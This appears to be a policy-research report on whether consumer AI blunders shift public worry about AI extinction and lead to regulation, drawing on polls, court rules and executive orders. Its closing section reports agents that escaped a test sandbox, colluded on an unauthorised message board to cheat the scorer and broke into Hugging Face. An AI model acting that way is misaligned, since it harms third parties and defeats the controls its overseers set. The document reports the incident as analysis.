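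However, the April 2023 starting point came less than two weeks after an open letter signed by Musk and many AI researchers called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. Concern may have been temporarily high and then faded as the warnings left the news. Grunewald noticed that web searches for existential risk also fell back after that spring. Three points of the 10-point drop had also occurred by November 2023, before any of the 2024 blunders.

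Opinion about AI in general followed a similar pattern. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. The drop from 2023 to 2025 counts against the idea that everyday problems pushed extinction out of people's minds, because concern about AI's ordinary harms should then have held steady or grown.

Americans rated AI's abilities higher in 2026 than in 2023 on three tasks, which is a problem for capability inference because it requires people to think less of those abilities. The share who thought AI was worse than people fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice, and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as people. The comparison skips the years in between, so people could have temporarily lost faith in AI in 2024.

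Growing familiarity with AI could also explain the results of both surveys. Between 2023 and 2025, millions of people began using chatbots at work and at home, and no disaster followed. Slovic's research suggests that people find a hazard less alarming as it becomes familiar. That decline in alarm would have happened even if Google's AI had never recommended putting glue on pizza.

We know even less about Bing's effect on public concern. YouGov ran its first survey about seven weeks after Roose's column, so there is no earlier result to compare it with. The chatbot may have raised concern by several points before anyone measured it.

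### The rise in 2025

According to YouGov, the share of Americans with little or no trust in AI to provide accurate information rose from 43% to 50% between March and June 2025, while concern about extinction rose from 37% to 43%. Distrust spillover predicts this pattern, which followed two embarrassing failures. Grok's replies about South Africa could also have prompted control inference, since the chatbot seemed to be choosing its own subject.

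But Americans were becoming more negative about AI in many ways at once. The share who expected its effects on society to be negative rose from 40% to 47%. More people were very concerned about deepfakes, dependence on technology, lost creativity and less time spent face to face. Chatbot errors give people no reason to expect less face-to-face contact, so something broader than distrust of AI's accuracy probably caused the shift. Not every worry grew, however. The share of workers who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in their industry fell from 48% in August 2024 to 31% in June 2025.

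Expectations about AI's effects on society also began to worsen before concern about extinction rose. Between December 2024 and March 2025, the share who expected negative effects grew from 34% to 40%, while concern about extinction grew by one point. General distrust may take a few months to turn into fear of catastrophe, or the two may have risen together in the spring for unrelated reasons.

Distrust of AI's accuracy and concern about extinction did not keep rising together. By spring 2026, distrust had fallen from 50% back to 45%, while concern had risen from 43% to 45%. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance, so they don't refute spillover, but the evidence for it comes from a single three-month interval.

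### Why neither pattern shows cause

Long gaps between surveys make it impossible to isolate the effect of any one event. More than a year passed between the second and third surveys in YouGov's series, and that period included three famous blunders, a presidential election and several new generations of chatbots. Job worries were also growing. The share of Americans who told the Pew Research Center that AI would lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. People who fear for their jobs may come to dislike AI in general and then report more concern about all its risks, including extinction.

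YouGov also interviewed different people each time, so its polls can't show who changed their minds. In a group of 100 Americans matching the national figures, seven would lose trust in AI's accuracy and six would start to worry about extinction between March and June 2025. If the six were among the seven, distrust of AI's accuracy may have led them to worry about extinction. That could not be the explanation if they were six other people, but the national totals would be the same either way.

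Interviewing the same people again solves this problem. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) surveyed 1,320 Americans about AI in June and July, 1,241 of whom had also taken part in its previous survey, which ended in March. Researchers could use such a panel to check whether people who lost trust in AI's accuracy later became more worried about extinction. If a famous blunder happened between two surveys, they could also compare people who had heard of it with people who had not. This would be far better evidence than two national averages, though it would still not be an experiment, since people who hear about AI blunders differ from those who don't.

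Any explanation based on blunders must also account for the political gap. Only liberals became more worried about extinction, though conservatives could see the advice about glue just as easily. News coverage does not obviously explain the gap. Allaham and colleagues found that up to October 2024, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones, and that left-leaning American outlets wrote more about AI's lack of ability. If such stories mainly made AI look too weak to be dangerous, liberals should have become less worried. Distrust spillover fits the gap better, as does party politics, since liberals may have come to associate AI companies with the Trump administration.

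These polls are too imprecise to detect small effects. If a blunder made 2% of American adults more worried about AI, that would be more than five million people, but a YouGov poll with a margin of error of nearly 6 points would probably not detect the change. Similar results in two surveys therefore do not show that a blunder had no effect.

### What people expect AI to become

In spring 2026, YouGov asked about AI's capabilities in a way that could distinguish capability inference from displacement. Respondents compared AI with professionals at various tasks, both now and in ten years. The table gives the share who thought AI was, or would be, somewhat or much better than the professionals.

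| Task | Better now | Better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Predicting the weather | 33% | 40% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Providing customer service | 18% | 20% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Running a business | 12% | 14% |
| Making complex ethical decisions | 10% | 13% |

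Americans in the YouGov survey expected little progress. Capability inference depends on the assumption that later systems will stay weak, and many people apparently assume this already. One survey can't show whether AI blunders are the reason. If YouGov repeats the questions, a drop in the right-hand column after a famous blunder would be the best polling evidence yet for capability inference.

The same respondents gave a very different impression when the question was more general. Asked whether AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, 10% thought it already was and another 44% thought this very or somewhat likely. "Eventually" can mean centuries, so the answers do not contradict each other. But they do show that it is hard to find one number for C, the capability term in the C × U model. Someone can expect superhuman intelligence in the abstract and still doubt that AI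 will ever write a decent joke. (Only 10% expected it to beat professionals at stand-up comedy in ten years.)

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, reports that 52% of Americans worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A silly AI mistake would do little to reassure the 52%, because a criminal can use an AI that miscounts letters if it can still help with the crime. Capability inference should therefore reassure the 33% more.

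Poll questions about oversight and trust come closest to measuring U, the chance that a capable AI goes uncontrolled or is misused. In YouGov's spring survey, 80% were concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When distrust is this widespread, few people still have trust to lose after a blunder, though it could still deepen the distrust of others.

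### How wording changes the answer

In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, the highest recent figure for concern about extinction. This includes the 38% of respondents who were very concerned. The poll followed widely reported warnings about rogue AI agents. YouGov's figure from the spring was 45%, but the two polls asked different questions, so the difference does not show that concern rose sharply.

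A YouGov survey from early 2026 asked about technology in general. In the summer, the online magazine The Argument asked how likely extinction was (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The table combines the results.

| Poll | Date | Respondents' view | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | September 2026 | Concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten" human survival | 73% |
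| YouGov | March–April 2026 | Concerned that AI "will cause the end of the human race" | 45% |
| YouGov | Early 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will cause the end of the human race | 41% |
| Jain, for The Argument | May–June 2026 | Think it likely that AI will make humanity extinct | 27% of registered voters |

Almost anything "could potentially threaten" survival, and a threat can be averted, whereas "will cause the end of the human race" describes a completed catastrophe. Concern depends on how bad an outcome is as well as how probable it is, so someone could reasonably be concerned about the threat while thinking the catastrophe very unlikely. Quinnipiac's 73% and The Argument's 27% can both be right for the same reason.

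YouGov let respondents say they were not sure, and 18% did. Quinnipiac interviewed people by phone, and only about 2% gave no answer. Among people with an opinion, YouGov's figure rises from 45% to 54% and Quinnipiac's from 73% to 74%. The "not sure" option therefore accounts for about 8 of the 28 points between them. Wording, the panel, the phone interviews and the events of the summer account for the other 20, but two polls are not enough to work out how much each contributed.

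YouGov found that concern about "a technology" ending humanity was 4 points lower than concern about AI alone. It should be at least as high, since technology includes both AI and nuclear weapons. The difference is within the margin of error, but it may also reflect a known tendency to find a specific danger easier to imagine than the general category that includes it. If so, merely naming AI in a question makes extinction seem more plausible.

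Offering a middle answer has an even larger effect. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, while 39% said it does more harm. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) offered no such option in March when it asked about AI's effect on people's day-to-day lives, and 55% chose more harm. Roser points out that negative views outnumber positive ones in all five of the high-quality surveys he compared, however the pollsters phrased the question. The surveys are therefore much better evidence that negative views are more common than of how large the gap is.

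Questions about accuracy, the subject closest to blunders, vary just as much. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 21% of Americans trusted AI-generated information most or almost all of the time. About a week later, 47% told YouGov that they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information. Comparing the two polls as if they had asked the same question would make trust appear to have more than doubled.

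People also tend to agree with statements that pollsters put to them. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% agreed that it would have valuable ones. These figures add up to 121%, so at least 21% of respondents agreed with both statements if everyone answered both questions. More people also thought such uses of AI would make life better for the average person (45.4%) than worse (34.9%). A campaigner could accurately quote the first figure, and a company the last two.

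News outlets can then change the meaning again. In mid-September 2026, three of them covered what appears to have been a single poll. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents saw a moderate risk. Common Dreams described the result as fear in *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). Two days later, Landymore (2026) credited the poll to Politico in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. A person can see a moderate risk without being terrified. When YouGov asked Americans that spring how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared". In SARF's terms, the outlets were amplification stations, since their headlines grew stronger with no change in the underlying poll.

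### Concern without salience

People can worry about extinction from AI and still give it almost no weight when they vote. The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 and found that 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. According to Jain, the magazine's director of political data, a quarter of all the voters surveyed thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

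Those figures imply that only about 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. So roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about 5% of all other voters. Rounding makes these estimates rough, but voters who believe AI will probably wipe out humanity seem hardly more likely than others to treat it as a priority. Either people feel that nothing can be done, or they use "likely" loosely in surveys.

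Jain and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, argued that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. They pointed out that voters oppose a ban on automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI. By that reasoning, a consumer AI blunder might make voters pay more attention to AI, because it happens on their own phones, but it could draw their attention to bad search results rather than extinction.

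Low salience also makes displacement hard to detect. If the studies of COVID-19 and climate change are a guide, blunders are more likely to displace attention than worry. But if only 6% of voters rank AI among their top two issues for any reason, and about 2% both rank it there and expect extinction, there is very little attention to displace. A fall from 2% to 1% would halve the latter group but still be too small for most polls to detect.

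Support for AI regulation is broad. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and in YouGov's spring survey, 75% wanted more regulation. But voters who rank AI below several other issues put little pressure on politicians to regulate it, even if they support regulation.

Salience could change quickly. Yank-Jacobs worried that "a crisis" would change it. Jain compared AI with abortion. Polls before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 had shown that doing so would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans.

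## What policymakers did after consumer blunders

Officials sometimes act on AI without pressure from voters, so blunders could affect policy on catastrophic risk even if public opinion hardly moves. A blunder might prompt officials to look harder at AI safety in general, use up the little time they have for AI, or lead only to rules about that particular failure.

### How an event reaches the agenda

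In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon explained new policies as the result of three largely separate streams coming together: problems, solutions and politics. Officials notice problems through statistics, sudden events and complaints about existing programmes. Specialists often work out solutions years before anyone wants them. Politics includes elections, changes of government and the national mood. When the three streams meet, a "policy window" opens briefly, and people Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs use it to push the proposals they favour. By this account, a chatbot's mistake supplies only a problem, and it probably won't lead to a new policy unless someone has a proposal ready and the government is willing to adopt it.

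Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) examines four kinds of sudden event: earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. It defines a potential focusing event as one that is sudden, fairly rare, harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, concentrated on a particular place or group, and known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. Consumer AI blunders are sudden, and the public and policymakers hear about them at once. But they are no longer rare and do little damage, so most could qualify only by suggesting greater harm to come. Birkland also found that events matter more when organised groups are ready to use them.

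Anthony Downs argued in 1972 that public attention to a problem tends to follow an "issue-attention cycle". A problem that only experts had worried about suddenly alarms the public, which is at first confident of solving it. People then realise what a solution would require, lose interest and turn to something else. The agencies and rules created during the alarm often survive, so a rule written in a hurry after a blunder could remain in force long after the public has lost interest in the blunder.

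A rule that follows a blunder may have had other causes. Four tests help to judge the connection:

- **Citation.** If the official text mentions the blunder, its authors at least found it useful, though they may have added a famous example to a rule they already wanted.
- **Speed.** Action within days or weeks suggests a reaction.
- **Prior agenda.** If officials were already working on the issue, the blunder can only have strengthened or hastened their response.
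- **Risk addressed.** A rule may cover the particular failure, the reliability of AI in general, or catastrophe.

### Gemini's images and the "woke AI" order

After Gemini's pictures of America's founding fathers as people of colour spread in February 2024, Google apologised and said it had overcorrected for diversity, according to Michigan Public (2025). It also stopped Gemini from generating images of people while it worked on a fix, as TechRepublic's *Trump Exec Order Mandates No 'Woke' AI in Government* reports.

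Seventeen months later, on 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). The first of its three examples of the problem is "one major AI model" that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the founding fathers and Vikings. The order doesn't name Google, but the reference is obvious, so it passes the citation test.

The policy response to Gemini was slow. In the meantime, Trump won an election, and some of the people angriest about Gemini gained influence over policy. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became Trump's top AI adviser, had criticised "woke AI" for more than a year, and his side had come to use "Black George Washington" as a cautionary example, according to Fortune (2025). MarketBeat reports that the ideas behind Trump's order on "woke AI" developed on the podcasts and social media feeds of Sacks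 and other investors. These investors were policy entrepreneurs in Kingdon's sense, and the change of government opened a policy window for them.

Conservatives were also complaining about a liberal slant in chatbots before the Gemini blunder, which became their best illustration of it. The complaints began in 2023, when examples circulated of ChatGPT endorsing affirmative action or refusing to write a poem in praise of Trump, according to a report carried by Jewish World Review. Michigan Public traces the theme back further, to the belief that social media companies wrote their content rules to silence the right.

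The order doesn't mention Grok's praise of Hitler earlier in July 2025, which was at least as embarrassing as Gemini's pictures and more recent when Trump signed. The order's other two examples are a model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people and one that objected to misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. All three examples suit an argument against diversity programmes, and Grok's praise of Hitler would not have. The administration seems to have chosen examples that fit its policy instead of basing the policy on the latest blunder.

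Policymakers also had to choose between two explanations of Google's blunder. Google said a correction had gone further than it intended. The investor Marc Andreessen, another Trump adviser, called the result "100% intentional", according to WCCB Charlotte's *Trump’s order to block ‘woke’ AI in government*. Google's explanation implies that it could not predict how its own product would behave, which is an argument for more testing. In the order, Trump took Andreessen's view instead and blamed a model "trained to prioritize DEI requirements" (diversity, equity and inclusion) over accuracy.

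The order's remedy is limited to federal purchasing. Agencies may buy only language models built to be truthful and ideologically neutral, and a vendor that breaks these terms may have to pay for its product's removal. The order says the government should hesitate to regulate what AI models do in the private market. It applies to language models and leaves later guidance to determine when agencies should extend the principles to other kinds. Its binding terms may therefore not cover image generators, even though one produced the order's most famous example.

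The order does not address catastrophic risk. Its phrase "existential threat" refers to the threat that DEI supposedly poses to reliable AI. It also allows exceptions for national security systems, where a failure could do the most damage. Vendors can show that they comply by disclosing a model's system prompt (its standing instructions), its specifications or the results of evaluations. These documents could also help a government buyer spot other kinds of bad behaviour, but only if the buyer were looking for it.

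### Invented citations in court

Judges reacted to a blunder much faster than the White House did. In Roberto Mata's lawsuit against the airline Avianca over an alleged knee injury, his lawyers submitted a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. Judge Kevin Castel demanded an explanation on 4 May 2023, in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Order to Show Cause* (2023). The lawyers stood by their research and only began to admit the truth on 25 May, according to the ABA Journal's *Lawyers who 'doubled down' and defended ChatGPT's fake cases must pay $5K*.

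In *Mata v. Avianca*, Judge Castel of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm on 22 June 2023. He also ordered the lawyers to write to each judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of an opinion. As the law requires, he limited the sanctions to what would deter others from doing the same. As with Microsoft's Tay, the users shared the blame for the blunder. It did little damage, and people could see what was wrong without understanding language models.

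On 30 May, before the penalty in Mata, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, became the first to issue a standing order on generative AI. By August there were four such orders, according to Ropes & Gray's *Judges Guide Attorneys on AI Pitfalls With Standing Orders* (2023). Starr required everyone appearing before him to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any of their filing or that a human had checked whatever it drafted. His order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Requires All Lawyers to File Certificates*, does not mention Mata, but he posted it five days after the lawyers in that case began to confess. *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In as Fake Citations Persist* says that federal judges started issuing such orders in response to the case.

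Starr's reasons went well beyond false citations. He called the systems "incredibly powerful" and wrote that they hold no allegiance to a client, the law or the truth, because their designers never swore a lawyer's oath. This is close to control inference, since a powerful system without loyalties would be worrying in many places besides a courtroom. Yet he asked only for a certificate, and a district judge can't ask for much more.

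At first the courts seemed to follow Downs's cycle. By February 2024, about 2% of more than 1,600 federal district and magistrate judges had issued AI orders, 23 in all, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. Illinois magistrate judge Gabriel Fuentes withdrew his after almost a year because he found it unnecessary and slightly burdensome, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*.

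Court cases involving material invented by AI then became more common. Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. It held about 712 decisions worldwide at the end of 2025, roughly 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Pfefferkorn, who writes on technology law at Stanford, noted that the fake citations continued despite judges' orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

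Two large states then adopted general rules. Since 1 June 2026, New York has let lawyers use AI without disclosing it, provided they check that their papers contain no "fabricated or fictitious cases", according to the New York Unified Court System's *The New York State Unified Court System Has Adopted a New Rule* (2026). A committee advising the court system had argued in January that lawyers already promise this when they sign a court paper, as Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) reported.

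Florida's rule, in force since 15 June, is narrower still. It requires anyone who signs a court filing to vouch that the legal authorities in it "exist and are accurately cited", wording that doesn't mention AI. In the Supreme Court of Florida's *In re* (2026), the justices refer to "hallucinated" authorities in general but not to Mata. Their main stated reason for the rule is the patchwork of AI requirements that local courts had created, and they also barred the lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure requirements. In Kingdon's terms, Florida acted on complaints about earlier rules and on a problem that had become routine, rather than on a single striking event. A blunder that keeps recurring can thus lead to policy even after it has lost its signal value.

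### The 2026 count

By 23 November 2026, Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases, Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, reports. The numbers for 2026 fell from quarter to quarter:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

These counts add up to 1,390. If they cover the whole database, 944 of its cases date from before 2026, but it held only about 712 at the end of 2025. That would mean Charlotin added more than 200 older cases later, and the counts for the most recent quarters will probably grow in the same way. The decline may be real, but it is probably smaller than it looks.

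Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models and tools. The new state rules can't explain how it began, since New York's and Florida's took effect only in the last month of the second quarter. Charlotin also told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". This is surprising from the person whose count media worldwide quote, and it suggests that the blunder has received more attention than its harm warrants. However, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) points out that the database contains only people who got caught, and adds that about 60% of the 1,058 American cases known in early June involved people representing themselves, who are unlikely to have read a judge's standing order.

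The same article shows that Mata has lasted as an example. Other courts had cited it between 265 and 289 times by June 2026, depending on the legal database. Castel's response also spread the error. He had attached one of the invented decisions to his own as a warning, and the two main databases, Westlaw and Lexis, briefly reproduced its full text, with links to other fake cases.

### Air Canada's chatbot

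In the Air Canada case, the official response came before most of the publicity. On 11 November 2022 the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that he could apply for a bereavement fare after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. Moffatt spent months asking for a partial refund, then took the case to a small claims tribunal in British Columbia, which ruled for him on 14 February 2024. The ruling turned one customer's dispute into a famous AI blunder, and the *Washington Post* story that Business Law Today cites appeared four days later.

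The Civil Resolution Tribunal applied ordinary consumer law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). To prove negligent misrepresentation, a customer has to show that the company owed him a duty of care and carelessly told him something untrue or misleading, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. The test comes from a 1993 Supreme Court of Canada decision. Moffatt met every part of it and received $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

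The tribunal didn't examine the technology behind Air Canada's chatbot. The airline provided no information about it, and the tribunal described chatbots only as automated systems that respond to a person's prompts. The customer used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so this well-known AI case may not have involved generative AI.

Air Canada raised one question with wider implications when it argued that it was not liable for what its agents, including chatbots, said. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Sookman (2024) sees *Moffatt v. Air Canada* as an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools, and Business Law Today points out that the decision does not come from a court.

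The principle that companies are responsible for their AI could apply to failures far worse than a wrong fare, and it would give developers some reason to be careful with powerful systems. But compensation works poorly against catastrophe, because no company could pay for the deaths of millions of people, and after the worst outcomes nobody would be left to sue.

### Why glue on pizza led to little

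Google's AI Overviews reached far more people than a lawyer's brief or an airline's help page, but their advice about glue does not seem to have led to any prominent law or regulation. It may have prompted letters, hearings or minor guidance, which are easier to miss. In December 2025, the European Commission opened a competition investigation that covers AI Overviews, but it concerns Google's use of publishers' content rather than wrong answers.

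Kingdon and Birkland suggest why the response was so weak. Google announced repairs within days, which removed much of the problem. The harm did not fall on any particular group, whereas invented citations wasted the time of judges, who could write rules for their own courtrooms. Sacks and his allies had a proposal ready for a blunder about George Washington, but nobody in politics had one ready for a blunder about pizza. Those differences seem to have mattered more than how many people saw the mistake.

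### How narrow the rules were

The table applies the four tests to the main responses.

| Response | Cites the blunder | Delay | Issue already on the agenda | Risk addressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Woke AI" order | Yes, without naming Google | 17 months | Yes, since 2023 | Political bias in AI that federal agencies buy |
| Starr's standing order | No | 26 days from Castel's demand for an explanation | False citations were; generative AI barely | Invented citations and bias |
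| Florida's court rule | No, only "hallucinated" authorities in general | About three years | Yes, through local court orders | False citations from any source |
| Air Canada ruling | Yes, it decides the dispute | 15 months | No | Misleading advice to customers |

All four responses deal narrowly with the failures that prompted them, which fits the hypothesis that blunders produce narrow rules and leave policy on catastrophic risk unchanged. But three of the four came from judges or a tribunal, who had little power to do more. Starr has authority over the filings in his court, and the tribunal could decide only Moffatt's claim. Their responses were narrow as much because of who responded as because of what the blunder was. Only the President could have acted on a broader lesson, so these cases include only one fair test of the hypothesis. People also remember these cases because they led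 to official action, so the cases can't show how often blunders lead to rules.

None of these cases offers a good counterexample, which would be a harmless blunder that led to a rule on dangerous capabilities or loss of control. The closest is Senator Elizabeth Warren's September 2025 letter to the Pentagon, which asked about its contract with xAI, worth up to $200 million, after Grok praised Hitler. She moved from an embarrassing chatbot to the military's use of the same company's AI, the kind of step that control inference requires. But the letter was not binding, and buying unreliable software for the armed forces falls short of catastrophe.

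### Which AI risks legislators mention

If blunders shaped legislators' views, legislative documents should mention unreliable AI often and catastrophe rarely. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) read the reports of 18 US state committees on AI and recorded every risk mentioned, however briefly. They compared the results with the research papers in the MIT AI Risk Repository. The table shows the five risk categories most closely related to blunders or catastrophe.

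| Risk | State committee reports | Research papers |
|---|---|---|
| False or misleading information | 44% | 37% |
| Lack of capability or robustness | 22% | 56% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 16% | 57% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 11% | 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 0% | 48% |

These percentages represent eight, four, three, two and zero of only 18 reports. The paper's text gives 13% for cyberattacks and weapons, but three reports out of 18 is nearly 17%. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the research papers were chosen for the repository for listing AI risks, while a committee may have had other work to do. Eleven of the committees set out to promote economic growth and ten to improve government services.

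No committee mentioned AI that pursues its own goals, while eight mentioned false information. This fits the idea that legislators notice familiar errors but not remote dangers. However, blunders don't explain the overall pattern well. Only four committees mentioned AI that is not capable or robust enough, the category that best describes an absurd answer. Half of all the committees discussed AI that works less well for some groups than for others, and half discussed AI whose workings nobody can explain. Both concerns are older and owe little to viral screenshots.

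*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including bills that never passed. The documents focused more on robustness, security and governance failures than on most social, environmental and emerging risks, such as the dangers of many AI systems interacting. Most documents that mentioned a risk gave it a few sentences at most, which is a reason not to read much into any mention of a risk, including a catastrophic one.

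The prominence of robustness is only weak evidence that blunders influenced Washington. A chatbot that recommends glue and a weapon that picks the wrong target both lack robustness, and the researchers combined six years of documents, including three years from before ChatGPT. They also used an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to classify the documents, after comparing several models with human reviewers on just six of them. Finding an effect of blunders would require breaking the counts down by month and looking for changes after well-known failures.

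Hearings might show more about what legislators ask when they have a choice. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. Three dealt with general rules for AI, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of insiders. None focused on a consumer blunder. Most of the witnesses represented the technology industry, and Leach argues that they shaped how senators understood AI and what kinds of regulation seemed feasible, which is a more direct influence on policy than a screenshot of a blunder. Leach analysed the stories that participants told rather than counting risks, so the study doesn't show how often extinction came up.

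Some senators were still considering catastrophic risks from AI in the months when the Gemini and Air Canada blunders were in the news. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (2024) quotes documents from two bipartisan groups that year, neither of which was a law. One group, led by Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, wanted to assess how likely artificial general intelligence was and how dangerous it would be. The other, which included Mitt Romney, proposed a framework to guard against AI that could help build biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

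The clearest setback for policy on dangerous AI came in May 2026, when Trump indefinitely postponed an executive order that would have set up government testing of advanced AI models. Executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing. Fortune (2026) reported that Sacks, who had by then left his White House post, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played key roles in lobbying against the order, even though much of Trump's movement favoured regulating AI. Sacks had earlier helped make Gemini's pictures the basis for a federal purchasing rule. Industry lobbying explains the different outcomes better than the idea that the White House had used up its attention on blunders.

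## What followed serious incidents and expert warnings

Consumer blunders have had little visible effect on policy towards dangerous AI. Officials reacted more quickly, and sometimes more broadly, to serious incidents and expert warnings. In 2026, however, incidents, warnings and rapid gains in AI's abilities came within weeks of one another, so most of the evidence doesn't show how much each contributed to the official response.

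### Driverless cars

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. AAA, the American motoring association, was already asking people whether they would be too afraid to ride in a fully self-driving vehicle, so there are polls from before and after the crash. The first three figures below come from *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018), and the last comes from The Drive.

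| AAA survey | Too afraid to ride |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| About a year later | 71% |

Fear rose by 10 points in about four months. Concern about human extinction never changed that much between consecutive YouGov surveys from 2023 to 2026. AAA found a year later that attitudes had not recovered. But fear had dropped by 15 points during 2017, so even after Herzberg's death it was slightly lower than in early 2017.

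The crash may not explain the whole rise. Insurance Journal (2018) notes that a Tesla driver also died in a crash in California that March, and that General Motors had told regulators the previous autumn about six crashes involving its self-driving cars. In April 2018, 63% of AAA's respondents said they would feel less safe walking or cycling near a self-driving vehicle, so the fear extended to people who had no plans to ride in one. AAA asked only about cars, so it is unknown whether the fear extended to other kinds of AI.

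Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after the crash. In 2023, California took 22 days to suspend Cruise's permits after a driverless taxi dragged a pedestrian. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles can suspend a permit at once when there is "an unreasonable risk to public safety", according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED reported that the department also faulted Cruise for failing to disclose full details of the collision. The collision strengthened a campaign that was already under way. San Francisco had earlier asked another state agency to set safety requirements before letting driverless fleets expand, according to the *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023).

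Cruise had also made embarrassing mistakes. In August 2023 one of its taxis got stuck in wet concrete, and several others stalled and blocked a street, but the company kept its permits. The department made Cruise halve its fleet that month only after a taxi had collided with a fire engine and a passenger was hurt. In this case the regulator's response grew with the harm rather than the embarrassment, though one company in one city is a small sample.

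### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using cybersecurity problems to test AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July.

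*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The reason they gave most often in their written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. They rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company limited them to studying the agents' behaviour, mostly over a single week. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or how far the intruders got.

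The known damage was modest. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The incident was serious mainly because hundreds of agents had attacked another company without anyone asking them to. It resembles Three Mile Island, where the radiation mattered much less than what people thought the accident revealed.

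The break-in also meets the premises of control inference far better than any blunder does. OpenAI had tried to isolate the agents and failed, and within weeks it told reporters that it had begun training a much stronger model on 28 August. In the C × U model, an absurd answer lowers C (capability) and may raise U (loss of control or misuse), while the break-in should have raised both. Some readers may have been reassured that the agents were only trying to do well on a test, but others may have worried more about a system that would break in for a test score.

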